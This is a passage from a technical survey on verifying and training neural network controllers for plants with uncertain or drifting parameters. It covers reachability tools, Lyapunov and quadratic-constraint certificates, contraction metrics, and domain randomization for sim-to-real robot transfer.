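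According to the manual, a closed loop with a neural network can contain any of CORA's continuous plant classes. For strongly nonlinear behaviour, the manual recommends CORA's polynomial algorithm together with polynomial zonotopes. But in the class for nonlinear plants with uncertain parameters, that algorithm works only if the parameter set is a single point. An analyst who wants polynomial zonotopes to represent the dependence on the mass has to append the mass to the state of an ordinary nonlinear plant instead. Althoff and colleagues mention this approach and add that nobody has thoroughly investigated whether it is better than using the dedicated class. For a plant with a neural network in the loop, the argument about the network step is a reason to append the parameter, because a set without a coordinate for p can't carry information about p from one control period to the next.

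Flow*, the library that CROWN-Reach uses for its plants, distinguishes between time-invariant and time-varying uncertainties. JuliaReach has a zonotope algorithm for linear plants with uncertain coefficients. It also handles both constant and time-varying unknown inputs, and its *International Space Station* example, which has 270 state variables, comes in a version for each.

NNV, another tool for neural network control, supports this approach less well. *Neural Network Control Systems*, part of its documentation, lists five kinds of plant, none with uncertain parameters. NNV handles continuous nonlinear plants with CORA's ordinary nonlinear class and zonotopes, so a user can append the parameter to the state, but the analysis keeps only the linear part of the dependence on it. The user can easily hide the parameter from the controller, because the network reads only the outputs that the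 user selects with a matrix.

No public comparison covers any of this with neural networks in the loop. Sasaki and colleagues write the competition's plants as x' = f(x, u), with no parameter set, so the competition results cannot show which tool best handles an unknown mass.

### Cutting the parameter range into cells

There is a cruder way to exploit constancy, and it works even with boxes. The analyst cuts the parameter range into cells and runs the tool once per cell. A constant mass lies in one cell and stays there, so if every run ends in "verified", the requirement holds for the whole range. With ten equal cells for the pendulum's mass, a tool that forgets all dependence still lets the mass jump about, but only within a cell 0.01 wide. In the example with the two opposite pushes, the spurious change in velocity drops from 0.04 to at most 0.005. (Checking only the end points of the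 range would be cheaper still, but it is a different method with its own conditions.)

Splitting the range into cells does not help when the unknown varies freely, because its value can move between cells at any moment. Separate runs, each confined to one cell, miss every signal that does this.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Althoff and colleagues count wⁿ regions for a fixed grid that divides each of n state variables into w segments, and the same formula applies to parameters. A drone might have an uncertain mass, three uncertain moments of inertia and four uncertain motor gains. Splitting each of these eight ranges in half takes 2⁸ = 256 runs. At 33 seconds per run, the time CORA needed for the competition's quadrotor, that is about two hours and twenty minutes. Ten cells per parameter would take a hundred million runs, or roughly a century on the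 same machine. The runs are independent, so many computers can share them, but this makes room for only one or two more parameters.

A tool can reduce the number of runs by splitting only where necessary. With the parameter appended to the state, it can directly use the 2008 paper's method for splitting a zonotope, which halves one generator and shifts the centre to either side. When a zonotope has many generators, the two halves usually overlap heavily, which wastes computation. Splitting along the parameter avoids this because p' = 0, so later disturbances and network errors never change p, and the halves meet only at its middle value. The two halves may still contain the same physical states, but for different masses.

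Althoff and colleagues nevertheless expected splitting the states to help more than splitting the parameters, because the spread of the states usually accounts for most of the linearization error. That is plausible for drain coefficients known to within one per cent. When the parameter range is wide, the unknown parameter causes much of the spread in the states, so it makes sense to split the parameter range first.

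### Parameters that drift

However, many parameters treated as constants change during operation, and a proof that assumes constant parameters does not cover those changes. For example, an aircraft burns fuel, bearings wear and warm up, and a delivery drone sets down its load.

A slowly varying parameter requires only a small change to the model. For the friction coefficient, the analyst replaces c' = 0 with c' = r(t) and treats the rate r as a disturbance with a small bound. In CORA this takes one more state variable and one more uncertain input, which the tool distinguishes from the network's command by its position in the input list. Suppose the pendulum's friction coefficient starts between 0 and 0.1 and changes by at most 0.001 per second. During the one-second run it changes by at most one per cent of its initial range, so the computed sets should be nearly as small as for a constant.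 Cells also work if each run allows the coefficient to move 0.001 beyond its cell.

The advantage shrinks over long runs. After a hundred seconds, the same rate allows the friction to have moved by 0.1, the full width of its range, so knowing its starting value no longer narrows down its present one. The augmented model is then worse than the assumption of free variation, because it admits values from −0.1 to 0.2, and negative friction would push the pendulum along. The tool therefore has to cut the set back to the permitted range from time to time. The analyst needs evidence for the rate as well as the range, and data sheets rarely give a rate.

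When a load drops off, the mass changes suddenly, and no useful rate bound covers the change. If the moment of release is known, the tool can stop then and restart with the new mass, using the last computed set as the initial set. If the change can come at any time and more than once, free variation is the right model. The 2017 competition had such a case, a platoon of three vehicles that may lose and regain radio contact at any time. The plant follows one matrix with contact and another without. CORA replaced the two matrices with all their weighted averages and let the weight vary freely. Althoff and colleagues report results from four tools on the platoon, and only CORA had a result for contact loss at arbitrary times. It took 7 seconds for the looser of two distance requirements and 61 seconds for the tighter one.

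## Third view: prove one certificate for the whole family of plants

The set computations described so far carry their excess from one control period into the next. A certificate avoids this build-up. It is a function or matrix whose properties an analyst can check once for all states, disturbances and parameters in the given sets. If the check succeeds, the loop is stable or safe for all time.

Most certificates follow an idea that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. The analyst looks for a function V of the state that is zero at the intended resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every motion of the closed loop. The state must then approach the resting point, as a ball slowed by friction settles at the bottom of a bowl.

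The pendulum with uncertain mass has such a function. The earlier stand-in controller T = −0.5θ won't do, because without friction it leaves the pendulum swinging for ever. Let the torque be T = −θ − 0.5v instead, under continuous feedback. Then

v' = 2 sin θ − q(θ + 0.5v),

where q = 4/m lies between 7.27 and 8.89. The function

V = 11θ² + 2θv + v²

satisfies V' ≤ −0.79V in every state and for every mass in the range, so V loses at least 54 per cent of its value every second. Proving this takes only a few small calculations, because V' depends linearly on q and on the ratio sin θ / θ, and only the extreme values of these two numbers matter. The inequality concerns a single moment, so it holds even if the mass jumps about within its range during the run.

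An outside torque of at most 0.01 adds no more than 0.18√V to V'. V therefore keeps falling until it is about 0.05, and from then on the pendulum stays within roughly 0.07 radians of upright. This bound is loose, since a steady torque of 0.01 tilts the pendulum by only 0.014 radians, but it holds indefinitely. A set computation that stops after twenty control periods gives no bound for later periods.

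### From activation functions to a matrix inequality

A real network is too complicated for a calculation by hand. The method of Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, keeps the network's weights exactly as they are and replaces each activation function by an inequality. The curve z = tanh(y), for instance, lies between the horizontal axis and the line z = y, so that

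z(y − z) ≥ 0

for every y. This is a quadratic constraint, and the wedge between the two lines is a sector. Reach-SDP uses relations of the same kind to bound a single time step.

The full sector is often too wide for a stability proof. Take a plant with one neuron as its controller,

v_{t+1} = 1.1v_t − 0.5 tanh(v_t).

The sector includes the function z = 0, which applies no control and lets v grow by ten per cent per step. If v stays between −a and a, however, tanh(v) lies on or above the line with slope tanh(a)/a for positive v, and on or below it for negative v. The controller is then strong enough as long as a is below 5, so every run that starts between −5 and 5 returns to zero. This range is also the loop's true region of attraction, the set of starting states from which it returns to its resting point. If the controller's effect is uncertain by ten per cent, the guaranteed region shrinks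 to the range between −4.5 and 4.5.

With a single neuron the method loses nothing. For a whole network and a linear plant in discrete time, Yin and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose a range for the input of each neuron in the first layer, around its value at the resting point, and compute ranges for all later neurons by interval arithmetic.
2. Find a sector for each neuron on its range, with lower slope αᵢ and upper slope βᵢ.
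3. Search for a positive definite matrix P and a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each neuron such that V = xᵀPx satisfies

   V(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t) + Σ λᵢ(zᵢ − αᵢyᵢ)(βᵢyᵢ − zᵢ) < 0,

   with every quantity measured from its value at rest.
4. Require in addition that the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 is small enough to keep the first layer's inputs within their chosen ranges.

The terms in the sum are never negative, so V must fall. The left side is quadratic in the state and the neurons' outputs, so the condition is equivalent to one symmetric matrix being negative definite, which semidefinite programming can test. The resulting ellipsoid lies inside the region of attraction, and every run that starts in the ellipsoid stays in it.

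A common objection is that the result is only local. Part of this limit is physical, since a motor with limited torque cannot catch a heavy pendulum that has fallen far enough, so the true region of attraction is also limited. The method restricts the region further. Wider ranges in the first step allow a larger ellipsoid, but they also widen the sectors, and at some point the search finds no P.

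Plant uncertainty enters as a further inequality. The analyst splits the plant into a known linear part and a block Δ that contains everything else. For the pendulum's mass,

(4/m)T = 8.08(T + δ), with |δ| ≤ 0.1|T|,

which is the quadratic constraint 0.01T² − δ² ≥ 0. The error vanishes when the torque does, unlike the additive disturbance that the first view puts in its place. Some unknowns, such as a delay or a motor's unmodelled response, satisfy no useful inequality at each single moment. For these, Yin and colleagues use integral quadratic constraints, which require only that a filtered version of the expression has a non-negative sum over time. Nonlinear terms such as sin θ can go into the same block. Their two test cases are an inverted pendulum and the steering of a car with an uncertain actuator.

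This convenience makes the analysis less precise, because the constraint on δ also allows a mass that changes at every step, and the sector for sin θ allows many curves that are not sines. The matrix also has one row and column per neuron, which becomes a problem for large networks.

### Limiting the network's slope before training

Yin and colleagues analyse an existing network, whereas Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, calculate before training how steep a network may be. They measure steepness with the Lipschitz bound L, which means that when the input changes, the output changes by at most L times as much.

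In this design, the command is Kx + N(x), the sum of a linear controller and a network. The closed loop is then a known linear system plus a remainder containing the plant's nonlinearity, the network's contribution and the effect of the parameters. A solver bounds the partial derivatives of this remainder over a region of states and the whole parameter set. These bounds again become quadratic constraints in a matrix inequality. A solution P proves stability for every network with Lipschitz bound L, even if the parameters vary freely over time. An algorithm then raises L and enlarges the region in small steps, adjusting K and P as it goes.

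Their example is

x₁' = −(1 + ω₁)x₂ + u₁
x₂' = x₁ + (1 + ω₂)(x₁² − 1)x₂ + u₂,

where ω₁ varies by up to 5 per cent and ω₂ by up to 10. After twenty steps the algorithm permits a Lipschitz bound of 1.1. The network trained afterwards has a bound of 0.82, so it qualifies without any further verification. The certified ellipse covers about 62 per cent of the area of the prescribed safe region.

The example is easy because the plant returns to the origin from nearby states even without a controller. The certificate also leaves the network only a small role. A Lipschitz bound limits the size of the network's response but not its direction, so the linear controller has to keep the plant stable even if the network pushes the wrong way. The main entries of K are about four times as large as those of the conventional optimal controller that Talukder and Kumar use for comparison. In 40 simulations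 with random parameters, the combined controller's median score was 4.92 per cent better than the conventional controller's.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

If sectors are the main source of imprecision, an obvious remedy is to use them only for what is really unknown. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, do this for a pendulum whose motor can deliver barely enough torque to hold it horizontal. Their certificate is a storage function V, which generalises Lyapunov's function to loops with a disturbance d and an output e:

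V(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t) ≤ s(d, e).

A loop with this property is dissipative. With s = 0, the inequality is Lyapunov's condition. With s = γ²|d|² − |e|², it limits the total size of the output to γ times that of the disturbance, apart from the effect of the starting state. A second condition keeps the state inside the set V ≤ ρ for every disturbance and every unknown block within their limits.

To check both conditions, Junnarkar and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN that cuts the region into boxes and bounds the expression on each one until the proof succeeds. It works with the actual sine function and torque limit. Before this check, training searches for states and disturbances that violate the conditions, then changes the controller and V to remove the violations. Another term in the training objective rewards a larger set.

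In one experiment, an outside torque of up to 10 per cent of the motor's limit disturbs the pendulum. In the other, there is no outside torque, but the torque reaching the pendulum may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25 per cent. For the frictionless benchmark pendulum, this range of error would cover masses from 0.40 to 0.67. The table gives the certified areas in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

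| Method | Area with 10% disturbance | Area with 25% input error | Minutes, 25% input error |
|---|---|---|---|
| matrix inequality | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 6.0 | 21 |
| V trained | 10.8 | 7.1 | 106 |
| V and controller trained | 12.5 | 8.1 | 115 |

The paper's headline figure, a region 78 times larger, comes from the first experiment. With the input error included, the area grows about tenfold, from 0.80 to 8.1. Most of this gain, 5.2 of the additional 7.3, comes from replacing the matrix inequality with α,β-CROWN while keeping the controller and V unchanged. This is the clearest available measurement of how much the sectors reduce the area. Training V adds 1.1 and training the controller another 1.0, for about an hour and a half of extra computing.

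The certified areas include every point that the proof covers for at least one setting of the controller's two internal states, so the area for a controller that always starts with both at zero could be smaller. The proof is for a pendulum discretised by Euler's rule with steps of 0.01 seconds, and it leaves out a small ball around the origin because α,β-CROWN can verify only strict inequalities. The final check runs in a box found by sampling the set V ≤ ρ and adding a margin, so the proof would have a gap if the box missed part of the set. Neither experiment combines a disturbance with an uncertain plant, although the theorem allows both.

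### When the resting point moves

A Lyapunov function has to be zero at the resting point, so all plants in the family must share that point. The upright pendulum meets this condition because holding it there takes no torque at any mass. The condition fails if the controller instead has to hold the pendulum at 1 radian, with T = −0.21 − (θ − 1) − 0.5v. The constant term is right only for the nominal mass, so the lightest pendulum comes to rest at 0.98 radians and the heaviest at 1.02, and no single Lyapunov function can have its minimum at both. Talukder and Kumar assume a fixed resting point, which they say is standard in this literature, and leave drifting ones to future work.

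The usual way around the problem is to compare two runs of the loop with each other, rather than one run with a fixed point. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) does this for linear plants with an uncertain block. Subtracting one run from the other cancels constant terms, including the network's biases. The slope of each activation function lies between 0 and 1, which gives quadratic constraints on the differences. If the matrix inequality has a solution, any two runs approach each other wherever they start, so the result is global.

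The global slope limits cause the same difficulty as in the one-neuron example, because they allow a slope of zero, which amounts to no control. In the paper's main case study, a spacecraft docking with another, a conventional linear controller therefore stabilises the plant, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. The thrust in each direction may be wrong by 5 per cent. Wang and colleagues bound the incremental gain, which is the largest ratio of the total difference in the states to the total difference in an added thrust disturbance, both measured as root sums of squares. The full matrix inequality gives a bound of 1.15. Replacing the network by its Lipschitz bound takes the least computation but gives 1.79 at best. Their method, which keeps part of the interaction between plant and network, gives 1.23.

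The less computationally demanding methods matter for deep networks. In a synthetic test with 50 neurons per layer, the full inequality ran out of memory at 80 layers on a 16 GB laptop. The new method produced a bound of 6.92 for 5,000 layers, compared with 7.61 for the best method based on the Lipschitz bound alone. Few controllers are close to that deep, so the result at 60 layers is more useful for control. At that depth, the new method gave a bound of 6.46 and the full inequality gave 6.41.

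Both runs in such a comparison have the same plant error, so the gain bound doesn't limit how far a spacecraft with weak thrusters strays from one with nominal thrusters. The runs also don't have to settle anywhere. Wang and colleagues construct a loop with time-varying uncertainty in which all runs approach each other but none approaches a fixed point. A pendulum held near 1 radian would behave similarly if its mass kept changing, since its resting angle would keep moving between 0.98 and 1.02 radians.

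For nonlinear plants, the corresponding property is contraction. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, by Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), trains a controller network and a metric network together. The metric is a matrix M(x) that defines how to measure distance near each state x. If the closed loop satisfies a matrix inequality throughout a region, the distance between two runs shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), provided that the runs and the shortest path between them stay inside the region. The training loss includes rigorous CROWN-type bounds on this inequality and reaches zero only when the inequality holds over the whole region.

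Interval bounds suffer here from the same loss of dependence as the expression p·x − p·x. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, the bounds on the standard form of the condition run from −5.75 to 1.5, which proves nothing because the value must not be positive. After a rearrangement so that fewer quantities appear twice, the bounds run from −5 to 0, and the proof succeeds. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, training and certification together took 644 seconds. The region includes positions within 10 metres of the centre, speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis and tilts up to 22.5 degrees. (A theorem on interval matrices reduces each check to 1,024 corner matrices.)

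Neither these figures nor the paper's theorems include a disturbance or an uncertain parameter. A short calculation estimates how large a disturbance the certificate could tolerate. The certified rate c is 0.1 per second, and the metric may stretch ordinary distances by a factor between 1 and √50. A disturbance that adds at most w to the rate of change of the state therefore pushes a run at most √50 · w / 0.1, or about 71w, away from the undisturbed one. Around a hover in the middle of the region, the nearest boundary is the tilt limit at 0.39 radians, so the guarantee would hold for w up to about 0.0055. This is close to the disturbance bound of 0.005 per state equation in Reach-LP's quadrotor test, although the two models differ.

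Without disturbance, the same stretching factor limits the starting error around a hover to about 0.056, a single number that combines metres, metres per second and radians. The exact distances of the learned metric might allow a larger error, but Harapanahalli and colleagues note that these distances are hard to compute. Some of their simulated runs left the certified region and came back. They leave a proof that runs stay inside to future work.

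### Goals with a deadline

A stability certificate is poorly suited to a timed requirement like the competition's, which allows the pendulum only angles between 0 and 1 radian from t = 0.5 on. For the torque T = −θ − 0.5v, the largest value of V on the initial set is 15.7. The angle is certain to be at most 1 radian once V has fallen to 10, but at the guaranteed rate this takes 0.57 seconds, which is after the 0.5-second deadline. In a simulation with the nominal mass, starting from the upper corner of the initial set, the angle is already 0.73 radians at t = 0.5. A better choice of V might prove the upper bound in time, but no choice can prove that the angle stays above zero, because every set of the form V ≤ ρ surrounds the upright position and so contains negative angles.

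Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, offer a partial answer. They compare the uncertain loop with a reference loop made up of the nominal linear plant and a classical controller that engineers already trust. Both loops start from the same state, so their difference starts at zero. Quadratic constraints and a Lyapunov-type function bound how large the difference can become. If the reference run meets the deadline with a margin larger than this bound, the neural loop meets it too. For the pendulum, a reference run that passes through 0.73 radians at the deadline would leave a margin of 0.27 radians below the upper limit.

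Zenati and colleagues also argue that this covers bad behaviour on the way to the resting point, which a region of attraction does not describe. They test it on a one-link robot arm and a model of the Apollo lander. However, the bound limits the largest deviation to a fraction of the two outputs' combined size over the entire run, so a long or large manoeuvre loosens it at every moment, including the deadline.

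## Fourth view: train over randomised plants and test by simulation

The proofs so far cover pendulums, drones, vehicles and spacecraft that move without gripping or stepping on anything. A walking robot or a robot hand constantly makes and breaks contact, and the forces on it jump each time. Engineers often train controllers for such machines by domain randomization, which means training in simulation on many plants with different masses, friction and motor strengths. They then test the controller on new simulated plants and on the real machine.

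One argument for this view is that a simulator computes one run at a time from one starting state, so contact and large networks are much less of an obstacle than in a proof. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a controller at OpenAI on a simulated plant with 170 numbers for positions and orientations and 168 for velocities, whereas the competition's quadrotor has twelve state variables. They also consider it impossible to model a Rubik's cube accurately, since its pieces flex, lock and snap into place. If they are right, a proof for the modelled cube would guarantee little about the real one, while a controller that copes with thousands of simulated cubes, each inaccurate in a different way, may well cope with the real one too.

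### The training procedure

Robotics papers call the controller a policy and one simulated run an episode. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, train a policy π to maximise

E_{p∼ρ} [ E [ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} | π, p ] ],

where ρ is the distribution of the plant parameters p, and r_t is the reward at step t. The inner average runs over episodes with one plant, the outer one over plants. For the pendulum, training could go like this:

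1. Choose ranges, say 0.45 to 0.55 for the mass and 0 to 0.1 for the friction, and a way of drawing values from them.
2. Draw one mass, one friction coefficient and one starting state, and keep the mass and friction fixed for the whole episode.
3. Run the network for twenty control periods, with a random push now and then, and award a point for each period in which the angle is where it should be.
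4. Adjust the network's weights to raise the average score, and repeat with new plants.
5. Test the result on fresh plants and on the machine. If it fails, change the ranges and train again.

Because the score is an average over the plants, a policy that fails completely on one per cent of them loses only about one per cent of the score, and training may not correct the failure.

Drawing a plant once per episode models an unknown constant, while random pushes model a disturbance that changes over time. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) uses both kinds of unknown. A delay between 0.03 and 0.04 seconds stays fixed during a flight, and a thrust error of up to 10 per cent takes a new value at every step. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), which describes a drone simulator, recommends randomising coefficients such as mass and drag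 rather than forces, so that the policy does not memorise disturbances.

### Two experiments at OpenAI

Peng and colleagues had a robot arm push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm (0.25 to 4 times the default), the damping of each joint (0.2 to 20 times the default), the puck's mass (0.1 to 0.4 kg; the real puck weighed about 0.2 kg) and its friction coefficient (0.1 to 5). They drew masses, damping and friction on a logarithmic scale, so a link was as likely to be lighter than its default as heavier.

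| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| no randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| randomised, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| randomised, sees the last 8 states and commands | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| randomised, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

Randomization clearly made the difference between failure and success. When Peng and colleagues kept the puck's friction fixed in training, success with the memory policy fell to 48 per cent, and with fixed link masses it fell to 64 per cent. Success fell further, to 25 per cent, without sensor noise and to 29 per cent without random timing. The advantage of memory on the real arm is less certain than the benefit of randomization, because with so few trials the gap between 70 and 89 per cent is only about one and a half times its standard error.

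The ranges in this experiment were set by hand. Two years later, Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice. Their automatic domain randomization begins with a single plant, calibrated against the real robot, so every range has zero width. From time to time the algorithm sets one parameter to the upper or lower end of its range, draws all the others at random and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it moves the end outwards by a fixed step if their average is above an upper threshold, or back in if the average is below a lower one.

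By the end of training for the Rubik's cube, the mass of the cube ranged from 0.036 to 0.158 kg, its size from 4.9 to 6.6 cm and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s². Gravity is known much more precisely than that, so these ranges show what the policy could cope with rather than uncertainty about the real plant.

Akkaya and colleagues compared automatic with hand-tuned ranges on the simpler task of turning a block to target orientations. They ran ten trials per policy and counted how many targets in a row the real hand reached, up to 50. After about two weeks of training each, the policy with hand-tuned ranges averaged 2.7 and the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3, although both exceeded 40 in simulation. A policy from a longer and larger run with automatic ranges averaged 32. An older policy had averaged 18.8 on the hand a year earlier but averaged only 4.0 after changes to the hardware and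 the simulation, so success on one version of a machine may not carry over to the next.

The best policy for the Rubik's cube, trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, completed a full scramble of 43 moves in two of ten trials. A full scramble is as hard as solving the cube. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces, and the policy completed no full scrambles when it relied on cameras alone.

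### Ranges in recent work

Papers on robot learning now routinely report their randomisation ranges, and the table shows examples from 2026. *SSR* (2026) and *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) train humanoid robots, and *GOTT* (2026) trains a policy that handles objects. *SkyJEPA* (2026) uses randomised flights to train a network that predicts a quadrotor's motion. Its experiments include real flights with a changed payload and different propellers.

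| Source | Mass | Friction or drag | Pushes or wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SSR* | −2 to +12.5 kg on the body | ground friction 0.2 to 1.25 | up to 0.4 m/s every 12 s |
| *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* | −1 to +2 kg on the torso | static 0.3 to 1.6, dynamic 0.3 to 1.2 | up to 0.5 m/s every 1 to 3 s |
| *GOTT* | object 0.5 to 3 times nominal | object 0.5 to 1.5 | up to 2 N |
| *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* | 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal | drag 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal | wind up to 1 m/s |
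| *SkyJEPA* | 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal | drag coefficients 0.1 to 0.5 | none listed |

Motor parameters usually have narrower ranges. *SSR* varies motor strength by 20 per cent either way, and *ODYSSEY* (2025) does the same with the actuator gains of a four-legged robot with an arm. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the quadrotor's thrust and inertia by 10 per cent and adds a random force of up to a tenth of its weight. *Push the Limit* (2026) applies the hardest pushes, suddenly changing the velocity of a humanoid learning to sprint by up to 1 m/s along each horizontal axis every 5 to 10 seconds.

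Two other humanoid papers, *Pro-HOI* (2026) and *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026), list the same friction ranges and horizontal pushes as *HoloMotion-1*. This suggests research groups reuse each other's ranges.

Drawing each parameter independently can also produce plants that cannot exist. Dynamic friction, which acts on a sliding foot, should not exceed static friction, which holds a resting one. Independent draws from the *HoloMotion-1* ranges would break this rule about 35 per cent of the time. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes the usual fix, which lowers the dynamic value to the static one and so makes the two equal in many plants. To avoid this, the paper draws the dynamic value first and then a static value above it. For drones, mass, size, inertia and thrust depend on one another, so *RAPTOR* (2025) draws a few basic quantities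 independently and derives the others from them. The ranges can then be very wide and still produce mostly realistic drones.

### Why a wide range can make a policy cautious

A plant with one state variable shows the problem. Suppose a velocity grows by half at every step unless the controller acts,

v_{t+1} = 1.5v_t + p·u_t,

and a memoryless controller applies u = −kv. If p is known to be 1, then k = 1.5 stops the motion in one step. Now let p be anywhere between 0.5 and 2 with equal probability, and choose k to make the average squared velocity after one step as small as possible. The best k is 1.07. On the nominal plant this leaves 43 per cent of the velocity after each step, and on the weakest plant 96 per cent. The controller has become cautious on every plant near the nominal one because a stronger response would overshoot where p is large.

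When p ranges from 0.4 to 2.2, the best k falls to 0.99, and the velocity grows from step to step for the lowest 6 per cent of the range. No other k would work for the whole range either, because stability requires pk to lie between 0.5 and 2.5, and the largest p is now more than five times the smallest.

Experiments show a similar trade-off, though it varies. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was lowest with the reference set that the paper adopts (0.20 m/s), higher with the wide set (0.27 m/s) and highest with the narrow set (0.35 m/s). Across several simulated tasks and learning algorithms, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) finds that narrow randomization often helps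 and that widening it further can undo part of the gain.

Randomising over even modest ranges can improve a policy. *GzDRL* (2026) simulates a quadrotor balancing a pendulum, with mass, inertia and motor response varied by 10 per cent. On 1,000 varied plants, the policy trained with these variations scored 643 on average, compared with 440 for the policy trained on a single plant. For the bicycle robot, however, randomising the actuator gains brought no clear benefit.

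The position of a range matters as well as its width. According to *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), a legged robot trained only with payloads heavier than the real one may hold its body too high and tip over. A robot trained on simulated ground with too much friction relies on grip that the real floor does not provide.

Akkaya and colleagues widened the ranges automatically and got better transfer the wider they became, which seems to contradict all this. However, their widest policies had also trained the longest, so the effect of width is hard to isolate. Gradual widening also makes learning easier, since policies they trained from scratch on fixed ranges took longer to train when the ranges were wider. Their policies also had a memory, which removes much of the need for caution.

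### What memory adds

In the example, a velocity of 1 calls for a command of −3 if p is 0.5 and of −0.75 if p is 2. A memoryless network sees only the velocity, so it has to give the same command in both cases. A network that remembers its last command and the velocity before it can calculate

p = (v₁ − 1.5v₀) / u₀

after a single step, and then choose the command that stops the motion. This works for any constant p other than zero, however wide the range. With an outside disturbance the estimate is less accurate, and if p changes at every step, the old value does not help.

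Recurrent networks learn something like this calculation without being explicitly trained to. The usual kind, an LSTM, updates a set of internal numbers at every step and carries them forward. Akkaya and colleagues trained a small second network to predict from these numbers whether a plant parameter was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the predictions were no better than chance. Later, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time for the size of the Rubik's cube, but only 50 to 60 per cent of the time for its mass, which probably matters less for turning the faces.

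Later flips of the cube also took the policy about 1.6 seconds less than the first, although part of the gain came from a better grip. When the researchers erased the policy's memory mid-episode, the next flip took longer. When they changed the plant's parameters instead, the policy also dropped the cube more often, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old plant.

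### When transfer is guaranteed in theory

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, ask how much reward a policy loses on the real plant compared with the best policy for that plant. They call this loss the sim-to-real gap. Over H steps it can be at most H, so a useful bound must grow more slowly than H. Their analysis assumes that

- the real plant is one of the simulated plants,
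- training finds the best possible policy with memory for the average over all plants,
- the plants have finitely many states and commands, and some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

For M plants, the gap is then at most of the order of

D·√(M³·H·log(MH)).

The proof constructs a policy that explores the real plant while controlling it and loses little on any of the M plants. The trained policy does at least as well on average, so its loss on any single plant is at most M times the constructed policy's average loss. If every two plants also behave measurably differently in some situation, the policy can identify the plant, and the gap grows only with the cube of log H. Without memory, no policy can keep its loss per step shrinking in the worst case.

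With continuous ranges, there are infinitely many plants. The bound then requires the policy's performance to change smoothly near the real plant, and the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a plant close to the real one. This is a theoretical reason not to make the ranges wider than necessary. Doubling eight independent ranges makes such a draw 256 times less likely and the main term of the bound correspondingly larger, although the actual loss may grow much less.

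The bounds are too loose for the experiments above. With only ten plants and D = 20, and ignoring the logarithm and the unstated constant, the square-root bound falls below H only after 400,000 steps, which is more than four hours at the robot arm's 25 steps per second. An episode in Peng and colleagues' training lasted 100 steps.

The assumption that every state can be reached from every other excludes the accidents that matter most in a safety analysis, such as a robot breaking a leg and being unable to walk again. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H.

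Real plants also have effects that no simulated plant includes. To account for these, Akkaya and colleagues added forces and command errors generated by a network whose random weights they redrew for every episode. In simulation, this worked better than using an opponent trained to make the policy fail.

Theory for continuous states exists mainly for linear plants with quadratic costs. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies parameter ranges that shrink around an estimate as experimental data accumulate. With enough data, the randomised controller's excess cost falls at the best possible rate. A design for the worst plant in the range can do better when data are scarce, because it stabilises the real plant even if the estimate is poor. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025), Fujinami, Lee and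 colleagues prove that gradient-based training finds the best linear controller for a sample of plants if the plants do not differ too much. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm that keeps the closed loop stable at every iteration, and leaves nonlinear and time-varying plants to future work.

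## Does it matter whether the unknown stays constant?

Disturbance methods and most certificates allow an unknown to change at every moment. Parameter methods usually hold it constant for a whole run, and so does domain randomization when it draws one plant per episode. For a given controller and a given set of values, let R_const(t), R_slow(t) and R_free(t) be the states that the closed loop can reach at time t if the unknown is constant, if it changes no faster than a rate r, and if it changes freely. Then

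R_const(t) ⊆ R_slow(t) ⊆ R_free(t),

so a safety proof for a free unknown also covers a constant one, while a proof for a constant is unsound if the unknown can vary.

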